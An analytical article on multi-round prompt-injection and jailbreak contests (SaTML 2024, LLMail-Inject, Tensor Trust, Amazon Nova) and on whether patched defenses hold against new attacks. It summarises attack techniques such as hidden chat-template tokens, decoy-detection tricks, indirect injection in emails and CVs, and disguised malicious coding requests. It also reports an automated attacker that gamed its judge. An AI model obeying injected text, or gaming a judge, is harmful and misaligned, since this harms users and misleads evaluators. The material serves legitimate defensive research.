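# Do LLM defenses hardened in one round of an adversarial game survive the next round?

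## How attack-and-defense rounds work and what it means to survive one

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Companies build chatbots, email assistants and coding tools on these models, and attackers try to make the products reveal secrets, write harmful code or act against their own users. Researchers and companies study the problem partly through contests in which one side builds defenses and the other attacks them. Some contests run for several rounds. In each round, a defender settles on a defense and attackers then try to break it. Between rounds, the defender may patch (or harden) the defense, which means making any change to it in response to earlier attacks. Companies go through the same cycle when they update a product that users have broken.

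A patch nearly always stops the attacks that prompted it, but it is much less obvious whether it stops attacks nobody has tried yet. A careless comparison between two rounds can give the wrong answer.

### Prompts, jailbreaks and injections

The developer of an LLM product steers the model with a system prompt, a block of text that comes before anything the user types. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an instruction to answer only billing questions. A system prompt may also contain the current date, or information that users should not see. The model reads the system prompt, the user's messages and any outside material, such as emails or web pages, as a single sequence of text.

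Prompt injection works because an LLM has no firm boundary between instructions and data. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model only ever predicts the next token. A database engine, by contrast, can keep commands separate from stored data, so that nothing in the data ever runs as a command. Developers can train an LLM to tend to give more weight to some parts of the text, but they can't guarantee that it always will.

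A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect when it arrives in an email, web page or other data. David C gives an example of indirect injection in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an attacker works against the user. The user may end up with leaked data, deleted files or emails they never meant to send.

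### The main kinds of defense

The easiest defense is to give the model more instructions. A developer can tell it to ignore commands inside emails, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. A technique called spotlighting also wraps the untrusted text in unusual markers, alters the spacing inside it, and tells the model not to obey anything marked this way.

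Filters apply fixed rules to a model's inputs or outputs. A filter may delete a secret string from every answer or block messages that contain known attack phrases. David C warns against relying on lists of bad phrases, since attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

A detector is a separate classifier or model that flags suspicious inputs or outputs. Its recall is the share of real attacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Most detectors have an adjustable threshold, and lowering it raises both rates. Some detectors examine only the text. Others use a second LLM to judge the input or output, or check the protected model's internal activity after it has read an email for changes that suggest an attack.

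Developers can also train the model further on examples of attacks paired with the right response, or limit what the system may do regardless of what the model outputs. For example, an assistant might be unable to send mail while it is reading mail from strangers. Such a limit does not depend on recognizing an attack.

### One round, step by step

The defender moves first. In the contest that Debenedetti and colleagues ran, teams submitted defenses for a chatbot with a secret in its system prompt, and other teams then tried to extract the secrets. The defenses did not change while the attackers worked. This gives attackers a large advantage, because they can study a defense that cannot be changed until the next round.

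Attackers' knowledge varies widely. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model: full knowledge of its internals, its output probabilities, or only its finished output. Contest organizers can separately disclose information about the defense. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a contest about attacking an email assistant, participants knew how each defense worked and which parts of an attack had succeeded, but could not see the system prompt or the assistant's replies. Defenders learn mostly afterwards, from logs of what the attackers tried.

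Competitions differ in how many attempts they allow. Debenedetti and colleagues allowed unlimited practice, followed by a scored stage in which attackers lost points for every new chat and could guess each secret only ten times. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament between attack bots and coding assistants, with 200 conversations for each pairing and at most five attacker messages in each conversation. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so it is hard to interpret without knowing whether an attempt is a message, a conversation or a whole task. If an attacker sends five failed messages and then a successful one in the same conversation, the rate is one in six counted by message and one in one counted by conversation.

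Someone then has to decide what counts as a successful attack. This is easy when the goal is to obtain a secret string or send an email with particular contents to a particular address, because a program can check the result. Harmful advice is harder to judge. Sahai and colleagues used an automatic scanner to find vulnerable code and had three human annotators judge the remaining conversations by majority vote. Automatic judges can be badly wrong when an attacker optimizes against them. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their automated attackers raised its score by repeating a string many times. This exploited the scoring method, so the higher score was little evidence of a weakness in the defense.

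The last measure is utility, or how well the defended system still does its ordinary work. Debenedetti and colleagues note that a defense that refuses every message would be impenetrable, so they tested every submission on ordinary questions and rejected those that did badly. Sahai and colleagues instead multiplied each defender's success rate by the fourth power of its utility relative to the original model. In their opening tournament, one team stopped attacks in 87.1% of conversations but kept only 74.7% of the utility, so its score fell to 27.1. A team that stopped only 50.3% and lost no utility scored 50.3. Defenses can reduce utility outside contests too. On a set of office and travel tasks, Nasr and colleagues measured a utility of 74% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense and 39% with either of two commonly available detectors in front of it.

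### Four cells for two rounds

S(A,D) is the success rate of attacks A against defense D. D1 is the original defense and D2 is the patched one. A1 is everything the attackers tried against D1, and A2 is everything they tried against D2. Two rounds give four success rates, one for each pairing of an attack set with a defense.

| | Original defense (D1) | Patched defense (D2) |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks (A1) | S(A1,D1), old on old | S(A1,D2), old on new |
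| New attacks (A2) | S(A2,D1), new on old | S(A2,D2), new on new |

The contest tests old attacks against the old defense and new attacks against the new defense. The other two combinations require a replay test, which runs each round's attacks against the other round's defense.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a reason to keep these rates apart. They distinguish the system an attack is built on from the system it is later tested on. An attack is direct when the two are the same and a transfer attack when they differ. Old on old and new on new are therefore rates for direct attacks, and both replay cells are rates for transfer attacks. Anyone who treats the difference between old on old and old on new as an improvement in security is comparing two different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues add that two rates measure the same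 thing only if the goals, the standard of success and the way of counting repeated attempts also match.

In a hypothetical example, attackers succeed in 30% of conversations against the original defense. The defender patches it and replays the old attacks, which now succeed in 5% of conversations. The attackers then adapt to the patched defense and succeed in 28%.

- Old on old: 30%
- Old on new: 5%
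- New on new: 28%

The patch stopped five sixths of the old successful attacks when they were replayed, but the attackers have since regained 23 of the 25 percentage points they lost. A defender who stopped after the replay would miss this recovery. The remaining two-point gap may well be noise, since with 200 conversations in each cell, the margin of error on the difference is about nine points either way.

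This pattern is displacement if the attackers got their 28% by other methods or on other goals. Generalization would differ only in the cell for new attacks on the new defense. If that rate had been 8%, with about as much attacker effort as before, the patch would have lowered the success of attacks its makers had never seen. If the old attacks had still succeeded near 30% of the time against the new defense, the patch would have failed.

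Memorizing is harder to spot because it can produce the same three numbers as displacement. A patch that memorizes blocks particular texts, so attackers can get back in by rewording them, without a new method. To test for this, the defender can set aside a random half of the old attacks before making the patch, keeping near-copies in the same half. The patch has memorized if it stops only the half used to make it. If it stops both halves, it has captured something about the old methods, even if attackers later find different ones.

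All of this assumes that A1 includes failed attacks as well as successful ones. Defenders often replay only the attacks that worked, which sets the old-on-old rate at 100% by construction. Model outputs are also partly random, so some of those attacks would fail on a second try even without a patch. Rerunning them against D1 shows how much of the drop is due to chance.

### Why new attacks may fail on the old defense

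The remaining cell pairs the new attacks with the original defense, D1. Suppose, again with an invented number, that these attacks succeed in only 10% of conversations. The attackers kept whatever got past D2 and dropped the rest. They never needed to get past D1, so the low rate doesn't show that they have become weaker or that D1 is the better defense. Someone trying to break D1 would go back to the old attacks and succeed 30% of the time.

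In replays from the email contest, how well a defense held up against newer attacks depended on the defense. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran attacks from both phases through detectors of the kinds they had used in the first. The original text classifier caught 60% of first-phase attacks but 43% of second-phase attacks. A detector that reads the model's internal activity, in the version built on the older model, caught 76% of first-phase attacks and 90% of second-phase attacks.

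High success in this cell is more informative, because attacks that beat a defense they were not built for probably have some general strength. Biologists run the same cross-test, called a time-shift experiment, on bacteria and the viruses that infect them. As *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains, comparing only opponents from the same period can show almost no change while both sides are adapting, because each adaptation offsets the other. Researchers therefore hold one side fixed and expose it to opponents from its past, present and future. *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution* describes two expected results. Either later opponents do steadily better, which suggests general escalation, or opponents from the same period do best, which suggests adaptation to the current rival.

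Both can happen with LLMs. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained alongside the models it attacks, and reports that later versions of the attacker were almost always better against every version of the defender, including early ones. Because this attacker can write new attacks rather than reuse a fixed list, a poor result against an old defender would have been harder to explain away. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) similarly keep every version of an attacker and of a guardrail (a model that approves or rejects an assistant's actions). They measure S(A,D) for every pairing because training only against the latest opponent can reopen weaknesses that earlier attackers had exposed. A defender thus has reason to keep testing new versions against old attackers long after the original patch.

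The biological comparison also makes the invented example harder to interpret. A drop from 30% to 28% could mean that the patch achieved nothing, or that it made attacks harder while the attackers grew more skilled or worked longer. This is why generalization is defined in terms of comparable effort, and why it helps to count attempts as well as successes. In the first phase of the email contest, teams that eventually beat the text classifier needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success. Against a second LLM acting as judge, the average was 506.

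### The average attacker and the best one

The rates so far are averages over all attempts, and most attempts in an open contest come from unskilled attackers or people who resend the same message. In Debenedetti and colleagues' contest, only 4% of chats extracted a secret, yet attackers broke all 44 defenses at least once. In the first phase of the email contest, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report a team success rate, the share of teams attempting a task who eventually solved it. In one task, teams had to trick the assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, into sending out a figure from another email. Of the teams that tried, 60% succeeded against the text classifier and 17% still succeeded against all the defenses combined.

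Nasr and colleagues found the same gap in a contest with more than 500 participants. The success rate per submission was often a few percent or less. They could compare people with an automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of these, the best participant who tried them all on 75%, and the participants together on 100%. They warn that testing a defense against average human attackers can make it look stronger than it is.

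Part of the gap comes from repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance may rise faster if the attacker learns from each failure, or barely rise if the attacker keeps trying the same bad idea.

Security depends on the best attacker because attackers choose who attacks and how. One team of defenders in Debenedetti and colleagues' contest observed that a defense must hold against many possible attacks, while an attacker has to find only one that works. Once one is found, others can copy it. In an invented example, nine attackers each succeed in 25% of conversations and a tenth succeeds in 75%, for an average of 30%. A patch cuts the nine attackers' success rates to 3% but leaves the tenth's at 75%. The average falls to about 10%, which looks like generalization,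 but anyone who can hire the tenth attacker or copy his method can still succeed as often as before.

The average still matters for some purposes. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and a company that mostly faces such attacks benefits from a patch that stops them. But a contest can show only how well its best entrant did within the time and attempts allowed, and a better attacker may not have entered.

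## Patches built from a first round's attacks: two prompt-injection contests

Debenedetti and colleagues held a one-round contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The results show what defenders build when they have to guess the attacks in advance, but not whether a patch generalizes, because defenders had no chance to patch what attackers had broken. A year later, the organizers of Microsoft's email contest, LLMail-Inject, patched their own defenses after the first phase and then invited attackers to try again.

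### SaTML 2024, a contest without a second round

Each defense protected a random six-character secret in the system prompt of either OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Meta's Llama-2 70B. A defense could have three parts, each at most 512 characters long. The defense prompt added instructions directly after the sentence containing the secret. The Python filter was a program that received the conversation, the model's answer and the secret, and could change the answer before the attacker saw it. The LLM filter was a prompt that asked a language model to edit or block the answer. Defenders chose the order of the filters and could leave either one out. Few filtering tasks are easier than this one, because the defender knew the exact string to look for.

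The organizers measured utility with questions from two academic benchmarks and also inspected the defenses by hand. Teams submitted 72 defenses, and 44 passed.

Attackers then held 137,063 chats with these defenses, and 5,461 (4%) succeeded, breaking every defense. Most of this was not luck, since attackers succeeded in 610 of 1,186 attempts (51%) when each team's work on each defense is counted as one attempt. On average, nearly 14 teams broke each defense. Successful chats also tended to be longer. About 15% of them contained four or more attacker messages, compared with 6% of the failed ones.

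All three prize-winning defenses put decoys, or fake secrets, in the system prompt. An attacker who receives a plausible six-character string may think the job is done, whereas an attacker who is refused knows to keep trying. The scoring penalized this mistake, since guesses were limited and each new chat lowered the attacker's score by 50 of a possible 1,050 points. Decoys can also work when the model doesn't recognize an attack, because it can do exactly what the attacker asks and still give away the wrong string. A team named Hestia labeled one of its decoys as the first secret because it expected attackers to ask for whichever secret came first.

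Attackers learned to discount the decoys because the decoys never changed. WreckTheLine, a team that had built a decoy defense, noticed that some strings came back however it worded the request. It concluded that these were fakes and told the model to ignore them until a different string appeared. Practice chats used a random secret but kept the defense's fixed decoys, so a string that appeared in both practice and scored chats was almost certainly fake.

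Some attackers also found a way to check a candidate without using up a guess. Certain defenses responded differently when the real secret appeared in the answer, so the filter meant to hide the secret confirmed it. A defender with another round could have drawn new decoys for every chat, which would have removed the clue from the repeating strings but not the one from the filter's behavior.

One team, RSLLM, did go through a small patching cycle before the attacks began. It started with a naive defense, collected attacks that beat it, and added countermeasures. Its final prompt warned the model about translations, role play, unusual formats and several other tricks from the team's own tests. The defense won a prize, but attackers still broke it. Hestia's members thought afterward that defenses built on general principles might be less brittle than lists of known tricks.

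Six of the seven best defenses used Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following the defender's instructions. According to Hestia, GPT-3.5 was harder to manipulate, but when an attacker succeeded, it could also follow complicated instructions for disguising the secret, which got it past the filters. Llama-2 was easier to manipulate but usually output only slight variations of the secret, which filters could catch. Replacing the model between rounds may therefore change how well every other part of the defense works.

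### LLMail-Inject before the patches

In LLMail-Inject, the attacker sends one email to a simulated user whose LLM assistant can read and send email. The attacker wins if the assistant sends an email the user never requested, with the right contents and to the right address. Microsoft's rules set out four scenarios. In the first two, the user asks for a summary of the two or ten most recent emails, and the model always reads the attacker's message. In the third, the user asks about a topic, so a search component has to select the attacker's email before the model sees it. In the fourth, the attacker must also steal sensitive data from the inbox.

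The organizers paired each scenario with two models and five defense settings, which made 40 levels. The models were Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI had trained the latter to give priority to the developer's instructions over instructions elsewhere in the text. The defense settings were:

- spotlighting, which marks untrusted text;
- Prompt Shields, a text classifier from Microsoft;
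- an LLM acting as judge;
- TaskTracker, a detector that reads a model's internal activity;
- all of these together.

After each submission, attackers learned whether the model had received the email, whether a detector had flagged it, and whether the assistant had tried to send anything. A team whose attack failed could therefore tell whether to work on evading the detector or on manipulating the model. Each team could submit once per minute.

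The first phase drew 370,724 submissions, of which only 3,018 (0.8%) succeeded, but the best teams solved most of the levels. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, the winning team, which had one member, and the runner-up each solved 36 of the 40 levels, and the next two teams each solved 35.

The scoring also pulled the average down. A level lost 15% of its value for everyone each time another team solved it, so strong teams had good reason to spend their submissions on levels that almost nobody could solve.

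Attackers were already adapting during this first phase. The fourth-placed entrant had some success with the symbols that chat models use to separate one speaker's turn from the next. Because the LLM judge could detect these symbols, the entrant tried hiding them among web-page code, and also tried other languages and random changes to the text. As at SaTML, experience building defenses helped entrants break them. A team from the security company Trend Micro credited its early lead to its past work on injection detectors.

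### What the organizers changed

Microsoft opened the second phase on March 13, 2025. It kept only the two scenarios in which the model always read the attacker's email, and changed nearly every part of the defense.

The most direct patch was a blocklist of successful submissions from the first phase and paraphrases of them. To catch paraphrases, it blocked any new email that was too similar to a known attack. The organizers set the similarity threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a threshold from examples and limits how often it will be wrong.

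The standard version works as follows. The designer takes n harmless emails, scores each for its similarity to the nearest known attack, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To keep the false positive rate at or below α, the designer sets the threshold at position k in the list, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The filter blocks any email that scores above the threshold. With 999 harmless emails and a limit of 1%, k is 990. A new harmless email is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of scoring above the 990th. A designer can also run the procedure on paraphrases of known attacks, with the order reversed, to limit the share of further paraphrases that get through.

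Both limits depend on new emails coming from the same source as the examples. An attacker who knows about the blocklist can write something unlike anything on it, in which case the method has no guaranteed recall. Microsoft announced the blocklist publicly and called it high-precision, which means that nearly everything it blocks should be a real attack, but not that it would miss few new attacks.

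The other changes were broader:

- The organizers rewrote the LLM judge's prompt using submissions that had evaded it. This patch also came from the first phase's attacks, but it could describe a method and not only match particular texts.
- They upgraded Prompt Shields to its latest version.
- They rebuilt TaskTracker on newer LLMs. Internal activity differs from model to model, so this amounts to a new detector with the same design.
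- They added input sanitization, which cleans up an email's text before the model reads it.
- They changed the system prompt and the user's own request to discourage the assistant from following instructions in emails.

Since the organizers changed everything at once, nobody can credit the second phase's result to any single patch.

### From 0.8% to 0.3%

Attackers made 90,916 submissions in the second phase, and 306 (0.3%) succeeded. At the first phase's rate, about 740 would have succeeded. Some attacks still worked after the patches, but the success rate stayed below its first-phase level. Under full displacement, it would have returned to that level.

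Abdelnabi and colleagues report that nobody solved the level that put GPT-4o-mini behind all the defenses in the first scenario. This is the best single result for the defenders, but it doesn't rule out a low success rate. If attempts are independent and all n fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 900 failures, it could still be 0.33%, about the average for the whole phase.

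In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) later reanalyzed the data and counted how many submissions got through each step, which helps to locate the drop.

| Share of submissions | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| The model received the email | 97.74% | 99.88% |
| No detector flagged it | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| The assistant tried to send an email | 11.11% | 6.31% |
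| Full success | 0.814% | 0.337% |

The share of emails that no detector flagged barely changed, but the assistant tried to send something 43% less often. Among the submissions that got it to try, the share that fully succeeded fell by 27%, from 7.3% to 5.3%. These two declines together account for the whole drop.

The table suggests, but doesn't prove, that the new instructions to the model gave much more protection than the upgraded detectors did. Attackers saw whether a detector had flagged each email, so they could keep rewording an email until it wasn't flagged. The share of unflagged emails therefore partly reflects how long they kept trying. Better detectors might also have weakened the attacks, if attackers had to tone down their emails to avoid being flagged and the milder emails no longer worked on the model.

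The combined figures for both phases fit this idea. Hashmi and colleagues' counts imply that detectors flagged about 83% of the emails that got the assistant to try to send something, but only about 46% of the others. Emails forceful enough to control the model may be easier to recognize. Another possible explanation is that attackers whose emails worked on the model but got flagged sent many small variations of them, each adding to the count of flagged emails that worked.

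### Did the patches cause the drop?

The first percentage covers four scenarios and the second covers only two of them, so a proper comparison would use just the two shared scenarios. The published totals don't separate those out, but they do show that the search component missed only about 2% of emails in the first phase. Dropping the search scenarios could therefore have raised the success rate very slightly, but it can't explain a fall of more than half.

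The remaining scenarios should also have been easier, or at least no harder, since the attacker no longer had to get past a search or steal data. The drop therefore looks more like a real gain for the defenders. But beginners may have started with the first scenario and filled it with failed attempts, in which case its success rate could have been well below 0.8% even before the patches.

The attackers changed as well. The first phase offered $10,000 in prizes and the second $6,000. Microsoft had planned to run the first phase from December 9 to January 20, and reserved the right to extend it if at least a tenth of the levels had fewer than four successful teams. It ran into February, which suggests that few teams had beaten some of the levels. The second phase received a quarter as many submissions. If attackers succeed more often as they learn, fewer attempts will lower their success rate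 even against the same defense. But anyone who returned from the first phase started with weeks of practice.

Attackers could also reuse a winning email more widely in the first phase, when they could try it on many of the 40 levels. Across both phases, the 461,640 submissions contained only 208,095 different attacks. Some of the 3,018 early successes must therefore have been repeats, and the blocklist removed those emails from the second phase. The success rate would fall partly because attackers could no longer reuse them.

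The patched system was probably harder to break, but how much harder is uncertain. A cleaner experiment would have kept the old defenses running alongside the new ones in the second phase and randomly assigned attackers to one or the other, so that both groups had similar skill and the same time and prizes.

### Old detectors against new attacks

When the organizers replayed attacks from both phases, some of their detectors did worse on the newer attacks and one did better. Recall fell from 60.4% to 42.5% for the original Prompt Shields, a text classifier, and from 67.8% to 48.7% for another detector. It rose from 76.1% to 89.6% for the version of TaskTracker built on the older model.

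One possible explanation is that the old and upgraded versions of Prompt Shields share blind spots, so emails that second-phase attackers wrote to evade the upgraded version often evaded the old one too. The new TaskTracker read the activity of different models than its predecessor did, so evading it may have given attackers little help against the old one. If that is right, two detectors of the same design can fail on different attacks when they rely on different models. The recall figures alone don't establish this, since the attacks also changed in many other ways.

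A defense's score on old attacks can overestimate or underestimate its performance on new ones. A company that tested Prompt Shields only on a static set of attacks from the first phase would have overestimated its recall on the next wave by about 18 percentage points.

Hashmi and colleagues took a more direct approach and used the first phase's data to build new classifiers to predict which submissions would get past the defenses, make the assistant use its email tool, or fully succeed. They first tested the classifiers on a random portion of the data, then trained them on the first phase and tested them on the second. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are real positives) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

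| What the classifier predicts | Random split | First phase to second | Same, with the best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email evades the defense | 0.821 | 0.457 | 0.654 |
| Assistant uses the email tool | 0.527 | 0.077 | 0.137 |
| Full success | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.024 |

The random split gave much better results because it puts similar emails in both the training data and the test data. A defender who evaluates a patch on a random split will probably overestimate how well it will work in the next round. However, part of the fall in F1 occurred because successes and tool calls were rarer in the second phase. F1 tends to fall when the thing to be predicted becomes rarer, even if the classifier is just as good at telling cases apart.

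Another measure, AUC, avoids this problem. It is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers trained on the first phase had an AUC of 0.455 for predicting which second-phase emails would evade the defenses, slightly worse than guessing. Among emails that had already evaded the defenses, their AUC for predicting a tool call was 0.704. The features that had helped emails past the old defenses were therefore useless for predicting what would get past the new ones, but some of the features that made the model act on an email still predicted tool calls.

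This is roughly what one would expect if the patches changed the detectors a lot but the models' underlying weakness only a little. But the mix of levels may have contributed to the first figure, because every email counted as having evaded detection on levels with only spotlighting. The classifiers may therefore have partly learned which levels had detectors.

Hashmi and colleagues draw a different lesson. They conclude that the later steps are easier to learn, because the classifiers kept an F1 of 0.939 when predicting whether a tool call had the right destination. But by their counts, about 84% of the calls that no detector had flagged did have the right destination, so a rule that labels every call correct would score an F1 of about 0.91 on that group. Measured by AUC, the destination was harder to predict (0.625) than the tool call itself.

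Their tests also show that training a detector mainly on attacks can cause many false alarms. One detector trained on LLMail-Inject and a second injection dataset wrongly flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless texts containing words typical of attacks, apparently because it had learned to react to those words. Adding such texts to the training data cut this to 0.6%, while F1 on the second dataset fell only from 0.770 to 0.730.

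These simple classifiers mostly count words and short phrases, so a large language model trained on the same emails might have carried over better. Still, when Hashmi and colleagues trained a classifier only on LLMail-Inject, which has hundreds of thousands of attacks on one email assistant, its AUC on the second dataset was 0.572, little better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

### Tensor Trust, where players patched after every breach

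The LLMail-Inject organizers patched the defenses once for everyone, whereas thousands of players in Tensor Trust, a 2023 browser game, patched their own whenever they liked. Each player wrote an opening and a closing instruction for an LLM guarding their virtual bank account, and the game placed the attacker's text between the two. If the model replied with exactly "access granted", the attacker won and took up to a tenth of the defender's balance. After a breach, the game locked the account for up to an hour, and the owner could read the full text of the attack and rewrite the defense.

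Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analyzed the game's records from June 2023 to February 2024. Players attacked one another 415,644 times and succeeded in 7.9% of attempts, counted by message. Players who returned within a week of a breach changed their defense in 78% of cases. Attacks of the same family as the breach then succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often against them, relative to other defenders.

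The comparison with other defenders helps distinguish attacks that the patch blocked from attacks that had stopped working on everyone, perhaps because the underlying model had changed. It doesn't remove every problem, because Chen and colleagues looked at attacks that had just succeeded, and some of those would probably have failed on a second try even without a patch.

The definition of "family" also limits what the result shows. Chen and colleagues grouped attacks by how many five-character sequences they shared, so attacks in the same family have much of their wording in common. The 24.5-point drop therefore suggests that players' patches worked on close variations as well as exact copies, but it doesn't show that they worked on new methods. An attack that used the same idea in entirely different words would usually belong to another family.

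Players who read the attacks against them could learn how to repair their defenses, but they could also copy those attacks and use them on others. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks circulating at the time that had never reached them. Among successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, about 23% used a text that the attacker had first received from another player.

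An attack that one player had patched against thus remained useful against everyone who hadn't. *Tensor Trust* (2023), the paper by Toyer, Watkins and colleagues that introduced the game, reports that many of the attacks also worked on other LLMs, and that the players' strategies made it easier to attack real applications. Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools could describe the technique behind an attack without showing its full text. That would make attacks harder to copy, but it would also give defenders less to test a patch against.

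## Three tournaments between attack bots and coding assistants

In the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge, five university teams built attack bots and five others hardened coding assistants. They met in three tournaments and a final, and both sides rebuilt their systems between rounds. According to *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026), both sides received the labeled conversations after each tournament. Defenders could therefore train on the attacks that had beaten them, and attackers could study what had worked.

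### How a tournament worked

Every defender started from the same coding model, which Amazon had built for the challenge and had not trained to refuse anything. It was small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters. Teams could train it further, rewrite its system prompt, and add rules, classifiers and small helper models, but the answer had to come from their version of the coding model. Amazon never gave attackers the model itself, so they could learn about a defense only by talking to the assistant.

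Each tournament had 5,000 scored conversations, 200 in each of 25 match-ups. Bots had to write in English or readable code so that human judges could follow them.

After the first tournament, on January 22, 2025, attackers complained that 200 conversations taught them too little about each defender. Amazon responded by adding a probing phase of 200 extra, unscored conversations per match-up before the second and third tournaments. Teams could not retrain or adjust their systems by hand between probing and scoring, though a bot that adapted automatically could use what it had learned. Amazon also shuffled the teams' identifiers each time, so an attacker could not simply prepare for an opponent it had met before.

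An attacker could succeed by getting either vulnerable code or malicious help. Vulnerable code meant Python code with a security flaw, which could come from an ordinary request. Malicious help meant code or a detailed explanation for carrying out a cyberattack. Amazon's code scanner, CodeGuru, checked for flaws of at least medium severity, and three cybersecurity experts judged only the conversations that passed. To save the experts from analyzing every snippet, Sahai and colleagues had them look mainly at the attacker's intent. If the request was malicious and the assistant replied with any code, the attack counted as a success.

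### The two scoring formulas

The organizers ranked attackers only against other attackers, and defenders only against other defenders. An attacker's score in a match-up was

attack success rate × (diversity / 100)

and its overall score was the average over the five defenders. The diversity term was there to stop a bot from finding one successful attack and repeating it 200 times. The organizers calculated it with BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, for every pair of successful conversations. The less the conversations overlapped, the higher the diversity.

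This penalty rarely had much effect, since diversity fell below 90 in only six of the 75 match-ups. In the most extreme case, an attacker with a 19% success rate scored 11.4 because its diversity was 60. A high diversity score is not evidence that an attacker had many methods, because BLEU compares wording and the bot could have used a single trick in many phrasings.

A defender's overall score was

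average defense success rate × (utility / 100)⁴

where the defense success rate is 100% minus the attack success rate, and utility is capped at 100. A defender with a utility of 95 keeps 81% of its points, and one with a utility of 90 keeps 66%.

The organizers kept making the utility tests harder to game. After the second tournament, they began disguising harmless coding problems with simple jailbreak techniques borrowed from the attackers, so that a defender that refused anything disguised would lose points. Other test conversations opened with a malicious request and then moved to a harmless one, to catch assistants that kept refusing. Attack teams also contributed harmless questions.

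Several attack teams took the utility questions they had been given and made them malicious. An assistant that refused everything resembling a utility question would do badly on utility, so these attacks were difficult to defend against.

### Results of the three tournaments

A dagger marks sums and means computed here from the tables that Sahai and colleagues published. All success rates are per conversation.

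| | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 5,000 † | 1,560 (31.2%) | 1,637 (32.7%) | 1,338 (26.8%) |
| – vulnerable code † | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
| – malicious help † | 587 | 237 | 178 |
| – technical failures † | 6 | 22 | 121 |
| Mean defense success rate † | 68.8% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| Mean utility † | 89.8 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| Mean defender's score, adjusted for utility † | 48.1 | 59.9 | 69.4 |
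| Highest defense success rate | 90.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Best attacker's score | 42.3 | 36.4 | 55.9 |
| Median attacker's score | 29.5 | 32.4 | 18.0 |

The defenders' mean score rose by about 21 points between the first and third tournaments, but their mean defense success rate rose by only 4.4. Most of the improvement came from higher utility. Utility accounted for all of the improvement between the first two tournaments, since attackers succeeded slightly more often in the second.

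The defenders still made progress. In the first tournament, one lost a quarter of its utility and another a sixth. By the third, none lost more than 5%, and they blocked a few more attacks. Sahai and colleagues suggest that safety and utility may not conflict for vulnerable code, because the assistant can write the code properly instead of refusing the request. But utility scores don't measure whether a patch stops attacks nobody has tried yet.

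The published success rates can be reproduced only by counting technical failures, conversations in which the defender's system failed, as successes for the attacker. In the third tournament, 119 of the 121 failures belonged to one defender. Excluding all technical failures, the overall attack success rates would be 31.1%, 32.3% and 24.3%, so the defenders' improvement in the third tournament was somewhat larger than it appears in the table.

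### From malicious help to vulnerable code

Between the first and second tournaments, successful attacks that elicited malicious help fell by 350 and those that elicited vulnerable code rose by 411, so the total hardly changed. Attackers seem to have switched goals, with good reason, since both earned the same score and malicious help had become much harder to get.

The order of the checks could have exaggerated the shift. Experts never judged a conversation in which the scanner had already found a flaw, so the extra 411 conversations with vulnerable code may have contained malicious help that nobody counted. Measuring malicious help as a share of the conversations left for the experts partly corrects for this. With technical failures also excluded, that share was 14.6% in the first tournament, 6.6% in the second and 4.6% in the third. The third tournament had only 72 more conversations with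 vulnerable code than the first but 409 fewer successes with malicious help, so uncounted cases are unlikely to explain the drop.

A bigger problem is that nobody outside the contest knows how often attackers asked for malicious help. Sahai and colleagues note that both sides concentrated more on vulnerable code as the tournaments went on. If attackers made half as many malicious requests, the number that succeeded would fall by half even against an unchanged defense. To separate this effect from that of better defenses, the organizers would have to publish the number of attempts for each goal.

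The experts' judgments were also noisy. Goyal and colleagues report that, in a set of 3,900 judged conversations, a majority of the three experts found malicious help in 593, but all three agreed on only 224 of those. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.385, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement alone wouldn't make successes fall by two thirds, but a change in judging standards might contribute. The organizers revised the judging guidelines five times, partly because of what they learned during the competition.

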